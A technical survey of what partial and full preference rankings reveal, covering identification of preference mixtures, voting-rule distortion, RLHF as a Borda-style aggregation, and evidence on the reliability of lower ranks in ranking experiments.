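How a resident ranks *c* and *d* affects their best choice only when both good letters, *a* and *b*, are missing, and then the answer can't show whether that person prefers *a* or *b*. The developer learns that half the town prefers *a* to *b* and that half prefers *c* to *d*, but not whether these are the same people.

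Falmagne proved in 1978 exactly what best choices reveal. As Caradonna and Turansick (2024) restate his theorem in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, two populations give the same best choices if and only if, for every option, the same share of people rank each possible set of options above it. In both towns, half the residents place only *a* and *b* above *c*, and the other half place *a*, *b* and *d* above it. Best choices don't reveal the order within those sets. Caradonna and Turansick also prove that any population can be turned into another with the same best choices by a series of exchanges like the one between Norton and Sutton, in which people who agree on which options are at the top swap their orderings of the rest.

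One full ranking per person is enough to tell the towns apart, because only Norton has residents who rank the options *a, b, c, d*. A best–worst answer is also enough, since only Norton has residents who name *a* as best and *d* as worst. A top-2 list is not enough, because in both towns half the lists are *a, b* and half are *b, a*. Two pairwise comparisons from the same person would work. If the developer asks each resident to choose between *a* and *b* and then between *c* and *d*, everyone in Norton who picks *a* also picks *c*, and everyone in Sutton who picks *a* also picks *d*. In this example, a full ranking therefore adds the link between a person's likes and dislikes, and the developer can get that link from short questions by recording who answered them. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) reports a similar result for choices among gambles, where joint data on a few menus can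 identify the mix of preferences if those preferences are suitably restricted.

The developer can also assume that some rankings never occur. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* that, with n options, best choices can identify the mix of rankings only if the developer allows at most (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2 different rankings.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that the developer can allow |
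|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

With three options, best choices always identify the mix of rankings. With nine, they can do so only if the developer rules out more than 99.5% of the possible rankings in advance. Even that may not be enough, since best choices can't distinguish Norton from Sutton, which have only four rankings between them.

A common assumption of this kind is single crossing. It puts the options in a fixed order and people along a line, and requires that if one person prefers the earlier of two options, so does everyone further along the line. This allows at most 37 rankings of nine options, and it identifies the mix. In Fishburn's example, however, only Norton satisfies the assumption if the fixed order is *a, b, c, d*, and only Sutton does if it is *a, b, d, c*. The choice data fit both towns equally well, so the developer's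 conclusion about lying and rudeness comes entirely from the order chosen at the start.

### How the two results fit together

Fox and colleagues prove that best choices among three options identify the mix, assuming a specific model and a rich supply of options. Fishburn's apparent counterexample is also correct, because the theorem depends on those assumptions.

The choice of model affects the conclusions even when the model fits the data perfectly. Turansick (2021) proves in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* that, with four or more options, best-choice shares that follow the Plackett–Luce formula can always be explained by other distributions of rankings too. Suppose again that everyone shares Maria's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The formula then gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column shows the result of applying a Norton-to-Sutton exchange to as many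 people as possible, which leaves the probabilities of the other twenty rankings unchanged.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| B, D, A, C | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| B, D, C, A | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| D, B, A, C | 11.4% | 17.1% |
| D, B, C, A | 5.7% | 0% |

Both populations give the same best choices from every menu. In the alternative population, though, everyone who ranks D first and B second prefers A to C, the advice to lie. A developer who fits the Plackett–Luce model will conclude that the middle column is right, but only the model's assumptions rule out the last column.

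Adding responses matters because new ones can combine features that the original four kept separate. Suppose the residents of both towns have weights of +1 or −1 for brevity, and +1 or −1 for a lie over rudeness. The developer now shows one short letter that advises a lie and two long letters that are rude. In Norton, the two tastes reinforce each other, so half the residents favour the short letter by 2 units and half favour the long ones by 2 units. As in the earlier calculation, the short letter gets 42.5% of the choices. In Sutton, the two tastes cancel for every resident, and the short letter gets 33.3%. No menu drawn from the four original responses could have shown this difference between the towns.

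This inference assumes that people like brevity just as much in a dishonest letter as in an honest one. Someone who refuses to send a lie may not care how long it is. In that case the sum of features is the wrong model, and the developer would misjudge the link between the two tastes. A full ranking of the original four letters shows that link without this assumption.

Economists don't have a simple rule for which models of preference let top choices identify the mix of preferences in a population. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, studies choices among gambles with money prizes. Top choices identify the mix if everyone maximises expected utility, and they still do if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointing outcomes. But under weighted expected utility, another modest extension of the standard theory, top choices identify the mix when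 there are three prizes but not when there are four or more.

### Several types of people, each with noisy rankings

Statisticians often use a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which assumes that the population contains a few types, each following a Plackett–Luce model with its own weights. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study which answer formats determine the weights and the sizes of the types. The table combines their results for two types with those of Zhang and colleagues. "Almost every mix" means all mixes except a set of zero volume.

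| Data from anonymous people | What the data identify with two types |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Almost every mix, with five or more options |
| Best choices from menus of three | Almost every mix, with four or more options |
| Top-2 lists | Not every mix |
| Top-2 lists and pairwise comparisons | Every mix, with four or more options |
| Best choices from menus of two, three and four | Every mix, with four or more options |
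| Top-3 lists | Every mix, with four or more options |

Best choices from menus of different sizes do well because the developer can combine them to recover top-2 lists. The share of people who rank *a* first and *b* second among four options equals the share who choose *b* from {b, c, d} minus the share who choose *b* from all four. The difference is the share who choose *b* only when *a* is removed. In Norton, this share is 100% − 50% = 50%.

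Identifying more types requires longer lists. Zhao and Xia prove that to identify every mix of three types, top-k lists need a k of at least five, and full rankings must cover at least six options. In their counterexamples, the types differ only in how they value one option relative to the others, and each type values those others equally. In 2019, it was still unknown whether long enough lists identify every mix of three or more types. Zhao and colleagues had shown earlier that full rankings of eight options identify almost every mix of up to six types.

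These results assume unlimited data. With real samples, the format can greatly affect how many people are needed. Suppose each half of Norton and Sutton is a Plackett–Luce type, with weights of 200, 100, 2 and 1 from its favourite letter to its least favourite. Best choices from {a, c, d} now differ between the towns, but only about 2% of people choose *c* or *d*. Of those who do, 45% choose *c* in Norton and 55% in Sutton. Separating the towns by two standard errors would take about 3,800 best choices from this menu. If each person instead chooses between *a* and *b* and then between *c* and *d*, the two answers match Norton's pattern (*a* with *c*, or *b* with *d*) 56% of the time in Norton and 44% in Sutton, so about 80 people are enough to separate the towns by the same margin. A full ranking contains both comparisons.

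In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to repeated pairwise choices by seven AI models. They acknowledge that their model may not be identifiable, so they tested it on artificial data with known orderings. The method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. For most of the AI models, the fit to moral dilemmas suggested between two and four orderings, but for DeepSeek-R1 14B it suggested 4.9, which is at the edge of what the method can recover.

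### What disagreement can mean

All these models assume that an answer reflects a preference, either stable or noisy. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) drops that assumption for pairwise comparisons. Some people may find the two responses tied or impossible to compare but still have to pick one. An even split then has at least three possible causes, which further questions could separate.

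| Cause of the even split | Two different people disagree | One person reverses an earlier answer | People decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's answer is pure noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps hold firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can compare the two | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Depending on the case, a developer should average out the noise, build different chatbots for the two camps, or ask a better question. Anonymous forced choices show only the first column of percentages, so a developer can't use them to choose among these responses. A lopsided vote leaves much of the same uncertainty. If 70% choose one response, anywhere from zero to 60% of people could have no real preference.

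Asking the same people again shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same leaning, to 1, when people form two equal and firm camps. They prove that it equals twice the gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person reverses an answer. If people split evenly between two options and reversed their answers 32% of the time, the rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, lasting disagreement would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. The calculation assumes that only a person's settled view links their two answers. People who remember and repeat their first answer would make the camps look firmer than they are.

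Repeated answers can't separate pure noise from an inability to compare, so the developer also needs to let some people decline. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, using single forced choices to decide how to handle disagreement worked little better than chance. Adding either repeats or the option to decline alone left two of the causes mixed up, while adding both reliably separated all three. The simulated people obeyed the theory's assumptions, including that people with no preference pick either response with equal probability. If people with no preference tended to pick the response on the left, forced choices would be even harder to interpret.

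A single full ranking from each person also can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from changes in each person's answers, because each pair of options still appears only once. Norton's rankings could come from two groups with stable preferences, or from residents who all switch between the same two orderings from day to day. Only a second answer from the same residents would show which. Even two comparisons from each user are useful to a developer who wants a single chatbot for everyone. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate how much people's values differ, then partly correct the error from fitting one set of scores to everyone.

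## Voting theorems: what a group decision loses without full rankings

Even a developer who knows exactly how preferences vary may have to give everyone the same thing. Many developers train one chatbot for all their users, just as a town elects one mayor. Voting theorists study how bad that shared choice can be when the voting rule uses only part of each person's ranking. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published an early example in 1784, with 21 voters and three candidates. Barnett translates the ballots in *The French Connection*.

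| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

When voters name only their top choice, A wins with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C. But the other 13 voters all rank A last, so A would lose a two-way vote against either rival by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

His remedy was to give three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Apart from a constant, a candidate's score is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to each rival, summed over the rivals. Without that constant, A gets 8 + 8 = 16, B gets 13 + 8 = 21, and C gets 13 + 13 = 26, so C wins despite having the fewest first places.

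### Measuring the loss

Borda's example doesn't show how much the mistake matters, because it leaves out how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. If the 13 voters who put A last only slightly prefer the others, electing A does little harm. Distortion measures the greatest harm consistent with the voters' answers.

In the metric version, people and options are points in a space, and the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance to everyone. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best option's, over every arrangement of points that fits people's answers. The definition assumes that people answer honestly.

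Some loss is unavoidable even with full rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options, *a* and *b*, one unit apart. Half the people prefer *a*, half prefer *b*, and the rule picks *a*. The supporters of *b* may stand at *b*, while the supporters of *a* stand halfway between the two. People's average distance is then 3/4 from *a* and 1/4 from *b*, so the distortion is 3. No deterministic rule, meaning one that never uses chance, can guarantee a distortion below 3.

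The best guarantees for deterministic rules depend heavily on the answer format. Here n is the number of options.

| Answer from each person | Best guarantee | With 4 options | With 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 2n − 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Top-2 list | n − 1, for n of at least 6 | 3.83 | 9 |
| Full ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figure of 19 comes from a case where ten options split the top choices evenly. The winner's supporters, a tenth of the people, may stand halfway between the winner and a spot one unit away, where everybody else and the other nine options are. For every ten people, the distances to the winner then add up to 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, which is 19 times the total of 0.5 for any other option.

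Sun and Zhu (2026) prove the exact worst-case distortion for top-2 lists in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*. With at least six options, a simple rule achieves it by electing any option with at least half of the first places or, if there is none, the option on the most lists. With ten options, some option must appear on at least a fifth of the lists, which lowers the worst case from 19 to 9.

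For full rankings, *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proves that a rule called plurality matching always keeps distortion to at most 3. The rule elects an option for which the voters' favourites can be assigned, one to each voter, so that every voter likes the option at least as much as the favourite they are assigned. In Borda's example, B and C meet this condition. A does not, because 13 of the favourites are B or C and only 8 voters like A at least as much as B or C.

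Full rankings are not enough if the voting rule uses them badly. For example, the worst case for Borda's rule gets worse as the number of options grows, according to Kempe (2019), *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*.

### Lists of intermediate length

Kempe also proves that any deterministic rule that sees only k places in each ranking has a distortion of at least

(2n − k)/k

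The bound applies to any k places in the ranking, not just the top k. A best–worst answer gives two places, so with ten options its distortion is at least 9, no better than a top-2 list. In the statistical calculations, however, naming the worst option was more useful than naming the second best.

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) proves that some rule for top-k lists guarantees a distortion of at most 6n/k + 1, where n is the number of options. This bound is useful when there are many options. With 100 options and top-10 lists, the best guarantee lies between 19 and 61, compared with 199 when voters name only their best choice. With ten options, the formula is usually too loose to help. It gives 13 for top-5 lists, but a rule could achieve 9 by ignoring the last three places on each list.

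Kempe shows that a cleverer one-round format can't avoid the problem. If there are n options and each person sends b bits about their ranking, the distortion is at least (2n − 4)/b − 1, however the bits are used. With 100 options and ten bits per person, the bound is 18.6.

Asking in several rounds can help. Anagnostides and colleagues analyse a knockout tournament, in which everyone votes on pairs of options and the losers drop out. With n options, this takes n − 1 pairwise votes, and the distortion grows only with the logarithm of n. With ten options, each person answers nine yes-or-no questions, which give at most nine bits of information, compared with up to 21.8 bits for a full ranking. With fewer than n − 1 pairwise votes, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

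A developer could also ask fewer people for longer answers. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that full rankings from a random sample of order n/ε² people are enough to keep distortion to at most 3 + ε with 99% probability, no matter how large the population is. Full rankings from a modest sample therefore give lower worst-case distortion than top choices from everyone.

### The worst case for Borda's voters

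These guarantees describe the least favourable set of ballots. Sun and Zhu also derive an exact formula for any particular set of best choices or top-2 lists. For top-2 lists, the distortion from electing option w is

1 + 2 × max[(1 − t)/t, (1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Here t is the share of people who list w, p is the share who prefer w to a given rival, and f is the share who put that rival first. The formula uses the largest value of the second fraction across all rivals. If people name only their first choice, the formula reduces to 2/s − 1, where s is the share who put w first.

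With three options, a top-2 list reveals the full ranking, so the formula covers both formats in Borda's example.

| Elected | Distortion from best choices | Distortion from full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| B | 5.00 | 2.73 |
| C | 6.00 | 2.23 |

If the rule uses only first choices, A is the safest winner. From those choices alone, everyone except C's six supporters might have ranked C last. The full rankings rule this out, because 20 of the 21 voters put C first or second. Nobody puts A second, so the full rankings add no support for it.

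We can check the figures for A and C directly, taking the distance between them as 1. A does worst if B, C and the 13 voters who dislike A are all at the same spot, and A's eight supporters are halfway between that spot and A. The voters' distances to A then add up to 13 + 4 = 17 and their distances to C add up to 4, a ratio of 4.25. C does worst if A's eight supporters are at A and the other 13 voters are halfway between A and C. The totals are then 8 + 6.5 = 14.5 for C and 6.5 for A, a ratio of 2.23. So C might still be the wrong winner, but its worst-case ratio is about half as large as A's.

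### When best choices do almost as well

The advantage of full rankings shrinks if the voting rule can use chance. The simplest such rule picks a voter at random and elects that person's favourite. Its expected distortion is always below 3, even though it uses only voters' top choices. Kempe gives another randomized rule that achieves 3 − 2/n, the best possible using top choices alone.

With ten options, the worst case for top choices alone is 2.8 if chance is allowed. For full rankings, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives a rule that achieves 2.1441, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that a newer one reaches 2.137. Little further improvement is possible, because *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2021) proves that no rule can guarantee less than 2.1126 when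 there are many options. Full rankings therefore reduce the worst case from 2.8 to about 2.1 if chance is allowed, and from 19 to 3 if it isn't.

However, the lower figures are averages over the random draw. In Borda's example, a randomly picked voter would elect A 38% of the time. Kempe notes that organisations, even university departments that understand the mathematics, almost never leave important decisions to chance. Random rules may suit a chatbot better, because giving different responses to the same question takes no extra work.

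Top choices also work well when values are arbitrary utilities instead of distances. Theorists usually require each person's utilities to add up to 1 so that everyone has equal weight. Distortion is then the highest average utility of any option divided by the winner's average utility.

In this setting, choosing the option with the most first places gives a distortion of order n², where n is the number of options. That option has at least 1/n of the first places, and each voter who ranks it first must give it a utility of at least 1/n. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/n², while no option can average above 1.

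Full rankings don't improve on this order of growth. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, applied here to ten options, each of eight options is the favourite of an eighth of the people, and each of the other two is second for half of them. If the rule picks a favourite, its supporters may value all ten options equally and everyone else may get nothing from it, which gives the winner an average utility of 1/80. One of the two runners-up may have a utility of 1/2 for half of the people, for an average of at least 1/4, so the distortion is at least 20. Picking a runner-up is riskier still, since everyone may care only about their favourite. Borda's rule can pick a runner-up in this way, so its distortion has no upper limit even with full rankings.

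Longer lists do help if a voting rule may use chance. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, report that the lowest achievable distortion from top-k lists of n options grows with n/k or √n, whichever is larger. With 100 options, distortion is of order 100 when voters name only their top choice and of order 10 when they list their top 10. Ranking the other 90 options doesn't reduce it below that order.

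### Why the assumptions decide the answer

The two settings can produce different winners even when they start from the same full rankings. The next table gives the worst case for each of Borda's candidates, assuming each voter's utilities add up to 1.

| Elected | Distortion from best choices | Distortion from full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| B | 5.71 | 5.07 |
| C | 6.75 | 5.00 |

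A is now the safest winner in both columns, though only narrowly with full rankings. This is because voters may place no value on their second choice. If A's eight supporters value only A, B's seven value only B, and C's six value all three equally, the total utility is 10 for A and 2 for C.

When distances represent how much people like options, they obey the triangle inequality. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, as a result, if one person likes options A and B, anyone else who likes A must also like B. Second-place rankings are therefore reliable evidence that an option is acceptable to many people.

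This assumption is doubtful for chatbot responses. Maria likes both the short letter and the long one, but someone else may love the short one and have no use for the long one. But Gölz and colleagues observe that leaving utilities unrestricted favours electing the option with the most first places, a rule that few voting theorists defend.

Full rankings also help when it is unclear whether the utility or the distance setting applies. Gkatzelis and colleagues designed a deterministic rule that uses full rankings to get within a constant factor of the best guarantee in both settings at once. They prove that top-k lists don't generally allow this. When voters list their top k of n options, any deterministic rule with a finite guarantee for utilities has a metric distortion of order n − k + 1, compared with n/k for a rule designed only for distances. For 100 options and top-10 lists, these are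 91 and 10, before constant factors.

### A reward model as a voting rule

Training a reward model on many people's comparisons is a kind of election. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise comparisons ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison, which gives the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every option its own score.

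If Borda's voters were annotators and A, B and C were responses, a developer would reach different conclusions depending on the format. The table shows the fitted Plackett–Luce weights, scaled to add up to 100.

| Data collected | A | B | C | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choices among all three | 38 | 33 | 29 | A |
| Pairwise comparisons | 23 | 32 | 45 | C |
| Full rankings | 19 | 33 | 48 | C |

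When people see only a single menu of three, the model fitted to their best choices reproduces the vote shares of 8, 7 and 6 out of 21, but it implies that 57% of people would choose A over C, when only 38% would. Collecting more best choices from that menu would not reveal the error. Showing people pairs as well would reveal it, because Luce's axiom fails for this group as a whole.

Pairwise comparisons and full rankings both lead to Borda's choice, C, but neither shows how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to score that information low, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives the minority of advice it depends on.

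### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to this problem. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes noisy pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A parameter β sets the noise, so that a response with utility 1 beats one with utility 0 with odds of e^β to 1. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility after training.

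If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses, even with unlimited users. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that one existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound. It doesn't give responses scores. Instead, it looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in pairwise votes.

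RLHF does worse. If nothing limits how far training may move the language model, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 5.5 in this example. With a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. This can happen when annotators mostly see one response that the language model rarely writes. The scores of the other responses then depend mainly on how they fare against that one, and can rank them in the wrong order. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

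The proof of the general bound uses an example in which a minority has strong preferences. Suppose 10% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 90% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.048. With β = 4.6, each pair of responses splits the users 50–50. A developer with one comparison per user can therefore find the special response only by guessing, even though its average utility is 0.10, compared with 0.043 for each of the others.

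Users' best choices would distinguish the special response from the others. If ten responses appear together and users choose by the Plackett–Luce formula, the special response gets 16.5% of the choices and each of the others gets 9.3%. Full rankings contain the same first places, but a developer who splits them into pairs and pools the pairs gets 50–50 again. This agrees with Gölz and colleagues' finding that, even when each user gives many comparisons, the bound still applies to any method that avoids options which lose every two-way vote, as both RLHF and Nash learning do.

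Borda wanted to avoid such options too, because he saw A's victory as an error. But with slightly different numbers, the special response would narrowly lose every two-way vote and still have the highest average utility. Whether best choices mislead or help therefore depends on how strongly people care about the option they name, which a ranking doesn't record.

### Using what the developer knows about people

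A developer can record who gave each answer instead of asking for longer answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the chatbot give different mixes of responses to different groups of users. The groups are fixed in advance and may overlap. With one comparison per user, their method eventually achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound in every group at the same time, measuring each group against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the training limits allow it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

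Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They also tested it on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which an AI model rated while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixes by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
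| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, training one mix for everyone left the worst-off group further from its best option than no training did. These simulated comparisons contained no errors, but the group method still did better than Nash learning when the researchers added noise.

The comparison somewhat favours the group method, because Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose tastes differ from the average. They also kept every mix, including each group's benchmark, fairly close to an equal mix, which limits the possible losses. The losses in both datasets are much smaller than the worst-case theorems allow, so a developer who can identify the relevant groups may need less detail from each person than those theorems suggest.

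## Experiments with people: whether lower ranks can be trusted

The theorems about full rankings assume that a person's lowest ranks are as reliable as the highest. Economists and market researchers began to doubt this in the early 1980s, when they asked people to rank products and analysed the answers one rank at a time.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so an analyst can fit it to everyone's first choices, then to the first and second choices together, and so on down the list. If the model is right, adding ranks should make the estimates more precise without changing them much. If people take less care lower down, the later choices will look more random, and adding them will shrink the estimated gaps between options towards zero, an effect economists call attenuation.

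### Four studies that raised the doubt

Beggs, Cardell and Hausman (1981) asked people to rank descriptions of hypothetical cars in order to forecast demand for electric ones. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model in which a car's value depends on its features. Economists call this version the rank-ordered logit. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* says that marketing researchers developed the same model independently and called it the exploded logit, because it breaks one ranking into several choices. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, Beggs and colleagues recruited households that owned several cars and seemed likely to favour an electric one. Such people may have ranked more carefully than the general public would.

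Chapman and Staelin (1982) found that the estimates could change a lot with the number of ranks used. Adding ranks reduces sampling error but can bring in careless answers, so they proposed a pooling test to decide where to stop. The analyst fits the top two ranks twice, once with the same values for both and once with separate values for each. If separate values improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the analyst keeps only the first choices. Otherwise the analyst adds the third rank and repeats the test.

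Hausman and Ruud (1987) studied rankings of eight mobile phones. Their estimates shrank steadily as they added ranks, as if the noise were growing. They proposed a model that multiplies the values at each rank by a scale, set to 1 for the first choice and estimated for the others. A scale of 0.5 means the gaps between options count half as much at that rank as at the top. When the options are about equally good, a choice made at that scale carries a quarter of the Fisher information it would carry at a scale of 1.

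Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) found that answers became less stable with each lower rank, even when people ranked only four options. At lower ranks, the coefficients on an option's features shrank, but some of the constants that measure its general appeal grew. Extra noise alone would have shrunk all the estimates in proportion, so something else must have contributed. Ben-Akiva and colleagues suggested that people may use different rules to choose at different ranks.

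By 2001, the usual explanation was that ranking many options tires people and makes their lower ranks unreliable. But the researchers in the four studies didn't measure tiredness. They inferred it from estimates that depend on the assumed shape of the noise.

### The same pattern from people who rank perfectly

*The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) showed that attenuation can appear even when nobody ranks carelessly. Its example has three options, which here can be Maria's responses B, D and A, with values 2, 1 and 0. Each person adds a random amount between −2 and 2 to each value, with every amount equally likely, and reports the exact order of the totals. The expected rankings among 96 people are as follows.

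| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| B, D, A | 44 |
| B, A, D | 20 |
| D, B, A | 20 |
| D, A, B | 5 |
| A, B, D | 5 |
| A, D, B | 2 |

When people rank three responses, an analyst can estimate the odds between two of them from how often each is ranked first, or from how often each is ranked second by people who put the remaining one first. The Plackett–Luce model implies that both methods should give the same odds.

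| Comparison | Odds from first places | Odds from second places |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 64 to 7, or 9.1 to 1 | 20 to 5, or 4.0 to 1 |
| D over A | 25 to 7, or 3.6 to 1 | 44 to 20, or 2.2 to 1 |
| B over D | 64 to 25, or 2.6 to 1 | 5 to 2, or 2.5 to 1 |

The second choices look much less decisive, although everyone ranked all three responses with equal care. Of D and A, only D can get a total above 2, since D's can reach 3 and A's stops at 2. Among people who put B first, D rarely gets a total that high, because it would usually have beaten B. This removes many of D's clearest wins over A, so the contest for second place looks closer.

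With Gumbel noise, knowing that B beat both D and A gives no information about whether D or A came second, so the odds stay the same at every rank. Other independent noise distributions generally lack this property.

The mistake also affects forecasts. With unlimited data, a model fitted only to first places gives the correct first-place shares in this example. A model fitted to the full rankings predicts that A will come first 10.3% of the time, when the true figure is 7.3%. Adding accurate information about second places makes this forecast worse because the model combines it with the first places incorrectly.

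The example can also reproduce the uneven changes that Ben-Akiva and colleagues saw. If the analyst measures everything relative to D, adding second places slightly increases the estimated gap between B and D, from 0.94 to 0.96, but reduces the gap between D and A from 1.27 to 0.88.

Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 samples for each of several noise distributions. In one experiment, 500 people ranked five options with three features. The table shows the average estimated coefficient on the first feature, whose true value was 1.

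| Ranks used | Gumbel noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Top two | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Full ranking | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With normal noise, Hausman and Ruud's model estimated scales of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 for the second, third and fourth choices. A researcher would probably have concluded that people were getting tired. A test for equal values at all ranks, like Chapman and Staelin's, rejected equality in 95% of the samples, compared with 5% when the noise was Gumbel. The test is less sensitive with small samples. In the three-option example, it rejected equality in 22% of samples of 100 people and 79% of samples of 500.

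How much the error matters depends on how the estimates are used. In the five-option simulation, the coefficients on all three features shrank by about the same proportion, so the trade-offs between them barely changed. Another simulation, also with normal noise, used options from a real survey about electricity suppliers. The simulated people would pay 1.66 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a well-known supplier. The average estimates were 1.73 cents from best choices and 1.63 cents from full rankings. The error is a greater concern for developers who train chatbots with RLHF, because RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between options.

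Full rankings still gave more precise estimates than top choices. With Gumbel noise, estimates from 100 people's complete rankings of five options varied about as much as estimates from 300 people's top choices. This roughly matches the calculated Fisher information, which is 3.4 times as high for a full ranking as for a top choice when the options are equally good.

People who rank from the bottom up could create the same illusion. Schechter (2009), in *The Apple and Your Eye*, raises the possibility that some people choose their favourite and least favourite first, then work out the middle. Suppose everyone repeatedly removes the worst response, following Luce's axiom exactly, and that B, D and A have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Then 80% of people rank B above A, odds of 4 to 1. But an analyst who assumes they ranked from the top will find odds of 5.8 to 1 in the first places and 2 to 1 in the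 second.

### Trying a different noise distribution

Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, made an earlier version of the argument and tested it on a survey of Australian nurses' job preferences. Letting preferences vary from person to person reduced the instability but did not remove it, as one would expect if part of the apparent noise came from real differences in taste.

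Another model, the rank-ordered probit, replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise. It calculates the probability that one set of totals would produce the whole order, rather than treating the ranks as separate choices, so a person's first choice affects what the analyst expects of the second. The calculation is much harder, which is one reason few researchers used the model until computers and approximation methods improved.

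Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, compared probit and logit models on simulated rankings of eight options, using 50 datasets of 500 rankings for each of four noise distributions. When the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, the probit estimates changed much less than the logit estimates as more ranks were added. When the noise was Gumbel, the logit estimates were stable and the probit estimates grew. A probit analysis could therefore hide some real carelessness in the lower ranks if the true noise is Gumbel.

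The researchers applied both models to two real surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms, including the Xbox, the PlayStation and an ordinary computer. The logit model's scales were significantly below 1 at the second, fourth and fifth ranks, using a lenient 10% threshold, while none of the probit model's were. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that the logit model was at fault rather than the students. That seems too confident for such a small sample. The probit model's estimated scales were still below 1 at every rank and generally decreased down the list, so the students may well have become somewhat less reliable at lower ranks.

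In the second survey, conducted in 2002, Hong Kong minibus operators ranked four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other features. The scales estimated from the 903 usable responses fell at lower ranks in both the logit and probit models. The decline was much smaller in the probit model but still statistically significant. If the noise is approximately normal, the operators did rank the lower options less reliably, but the logit model greatly overestimated the decline in reliability.

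In both surveys, the probit model fitted the full rankings better than the logit model. For the students, allowing for unreliable lower ranks worsened predictions of the least preferred platform, especially with the logit model, so discounting the lower ranks can discard useful evidence about what people like least.

### People who can rank only part of a list

The gaming data came from Fok, Paap and van Dijk, who offered a different explanation. Hausman and Ruud's model gives everyone the same scale at each rank, but some people may order a whole list carefully while others know only their favourite. Fok and colleagues (2012) therefore sort people into groups by how many places they can rank. A person in group k ranks the first k places according to the Plackett–Luce model and orders the rest at random.

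With Maria's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking B, D, A, C has a probability of 13.3% if she can rank the whole list. If she can rank only two places, it is

4/10 × 3/6 × 1/2 = 10%

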